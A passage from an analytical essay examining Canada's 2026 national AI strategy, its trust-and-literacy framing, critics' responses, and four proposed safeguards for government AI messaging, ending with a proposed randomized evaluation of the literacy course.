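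In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, Scassa, also a law professor, notices a similar softening within the summary. In the body, respondents call for strict regulation and penalties, but the conclusion reports a "general consensus" on certification standards, audits and literacy programmes. Scassa calls this "rather convenient" for a government already heading that way. The softening was not complete, since the conclusion keeps a call for strict liability laws. ISED also acknowledged that respondents were divided between optimism and scepticism.

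### Trust as the strategy's "north star"

The Canadian government published its strategy, *AI for All*, in June 2026. ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) calls trust its "north star" and argues that Canadians will benefit from AI only if they use it, and will use it only if they trust it. It cites a study that ranked Canada 44th of 47 countries for AI training and literacy and 42nd for trust in AI, and it calls low literacy and trust the "binding constraints". The same passage, which is about Canada's "adoption gap", mentions that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity. It treats this belief as an obstacle to using AI and does not consider whether it is correct.

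The strategy promises free basic training for everyone and aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12 to 60 percent by 2034. It also sets aside $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, partly for "transparent evaluations" of AI models, and promises a certification scheme for trustworthy products. In September, ISED's *Government of Canada launches National AI Literacy Initiative* (2026) announced a partnership with Amii, an AI research institute in Alberta, to provide the training. *Ottawa puts $13 million into AI literacy* (Friesen, 2026) reports that the training will target up to a million post-secondary students and more than 50,000 schoolteachers. A 90-minute version for all Canadians was due to open in December, according to *Minister says Canada’s national AI literacy training will go live next month* (Nichols, 2026).

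Critics saw the deficit model in the strategy. *Trust AI, they say* (2026), an editorial in the small Quebec newspaper The Equity, counts 43 uses of the word "trust" in the strategy and argues that blaming distrust on unfamiliarity is condescending. In the newsletter Disconnect, the technology writer Paris Marx cites a poll in which 68 percent of Canadians wanted strict regulation of AI even if it slowed development. Marx also notes that the auditor general found a government tax chatbot gave wrong information 66 percent of the time. People who distrust that chatbot have good reason to, and they don't need a course to correct them.

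The criticism is partly unfair because ISED doesn't treat trust only as a matter of education. The strategy promises new privacy and online safety laws, and its description of literacy includes spotting bias, misinformation and unsafe uses. But Osman (2026) reported on launch day that most of the safeguards lacked detail. In National Magazine's *Canada's AI strategy*, Scassa says the government clearly has no plans for a general law on AI risk, though she agrees that literacy is important.

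Tully and colleagues' results suggest that the training could also make people less keen on AI. If Canadians learn to judge chatbots well and then use them less, the course will have educated them but failed to promote AI. The strategy's list of outcomes has targets for the number of people trained and for business adoption, but none for how well people can judge AI.

### Four safeguards

**Disclosure of sponsorship** takes little effort, and the EPA case shows that an auditor can check it. There is less evidence that it protects people. Eisend and colleagues (2020) pooled experiments on sponsored content, mostly commercial advertising, and found that labels help people recognise persuasion and make them somewhat more resistant to it. In Kerr and colleagues' nuclear power experiment, the less trusted text won more support. Disclosure is still worth requiring, but it would have changed little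 in Canada, where the government already signed its messages.

Having separate bodies promote AI and assess its risks removes an obvious conflict of interest, but the record of Britain's Food Standards Agency is only indirect evidence that this restores trust. In Canada, one department, ISED, promotes AI adoption, ran the consultation and houses the AI Safety Institute. Moving the institute out of ISED would help most if it were also free to publish its advice to ministers, as the British agency is.

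**Publishing test results** is better supported by evidence, at least as a way to expose a misleading summary. Geist and BetaKit could challenge ISED's account because the ministry had published the experts' reports and the public's answers. Scassa credits ISED for this and notes that nobody had to file a slow freedom-of-information request. The same approach could work for AI safety tests, but not in the United States as long as the government doesn't disclose its testing framework. Publication also depends on journalists and academics reading the results, and nobody has measured how many ordinary Canadians heard about the discrepancies.

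**Independent evaluation of campaigns** is the only one of the four that directly measures how a message affected people's beliefs. The evaluators of *GM Nation?* showed how useful outside scrutiny can be, but such scrutiny is rare, and a government can ignore the findings.

Canada's training would be a good place to try it. An independent team could recruit 3,200 people and randomly invite half to take the 90-minute course immediately and the rest a few months later. It could then ask everyone to identify the wrong answers in a set of chatbot replies and say how confident they were. With about 1,600 people in each group, the team would have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.1 standard deviations, if everyone invited took the course. Paying each person $20 would cost $64,000, about half a percent of the initiative's $13 million budget.
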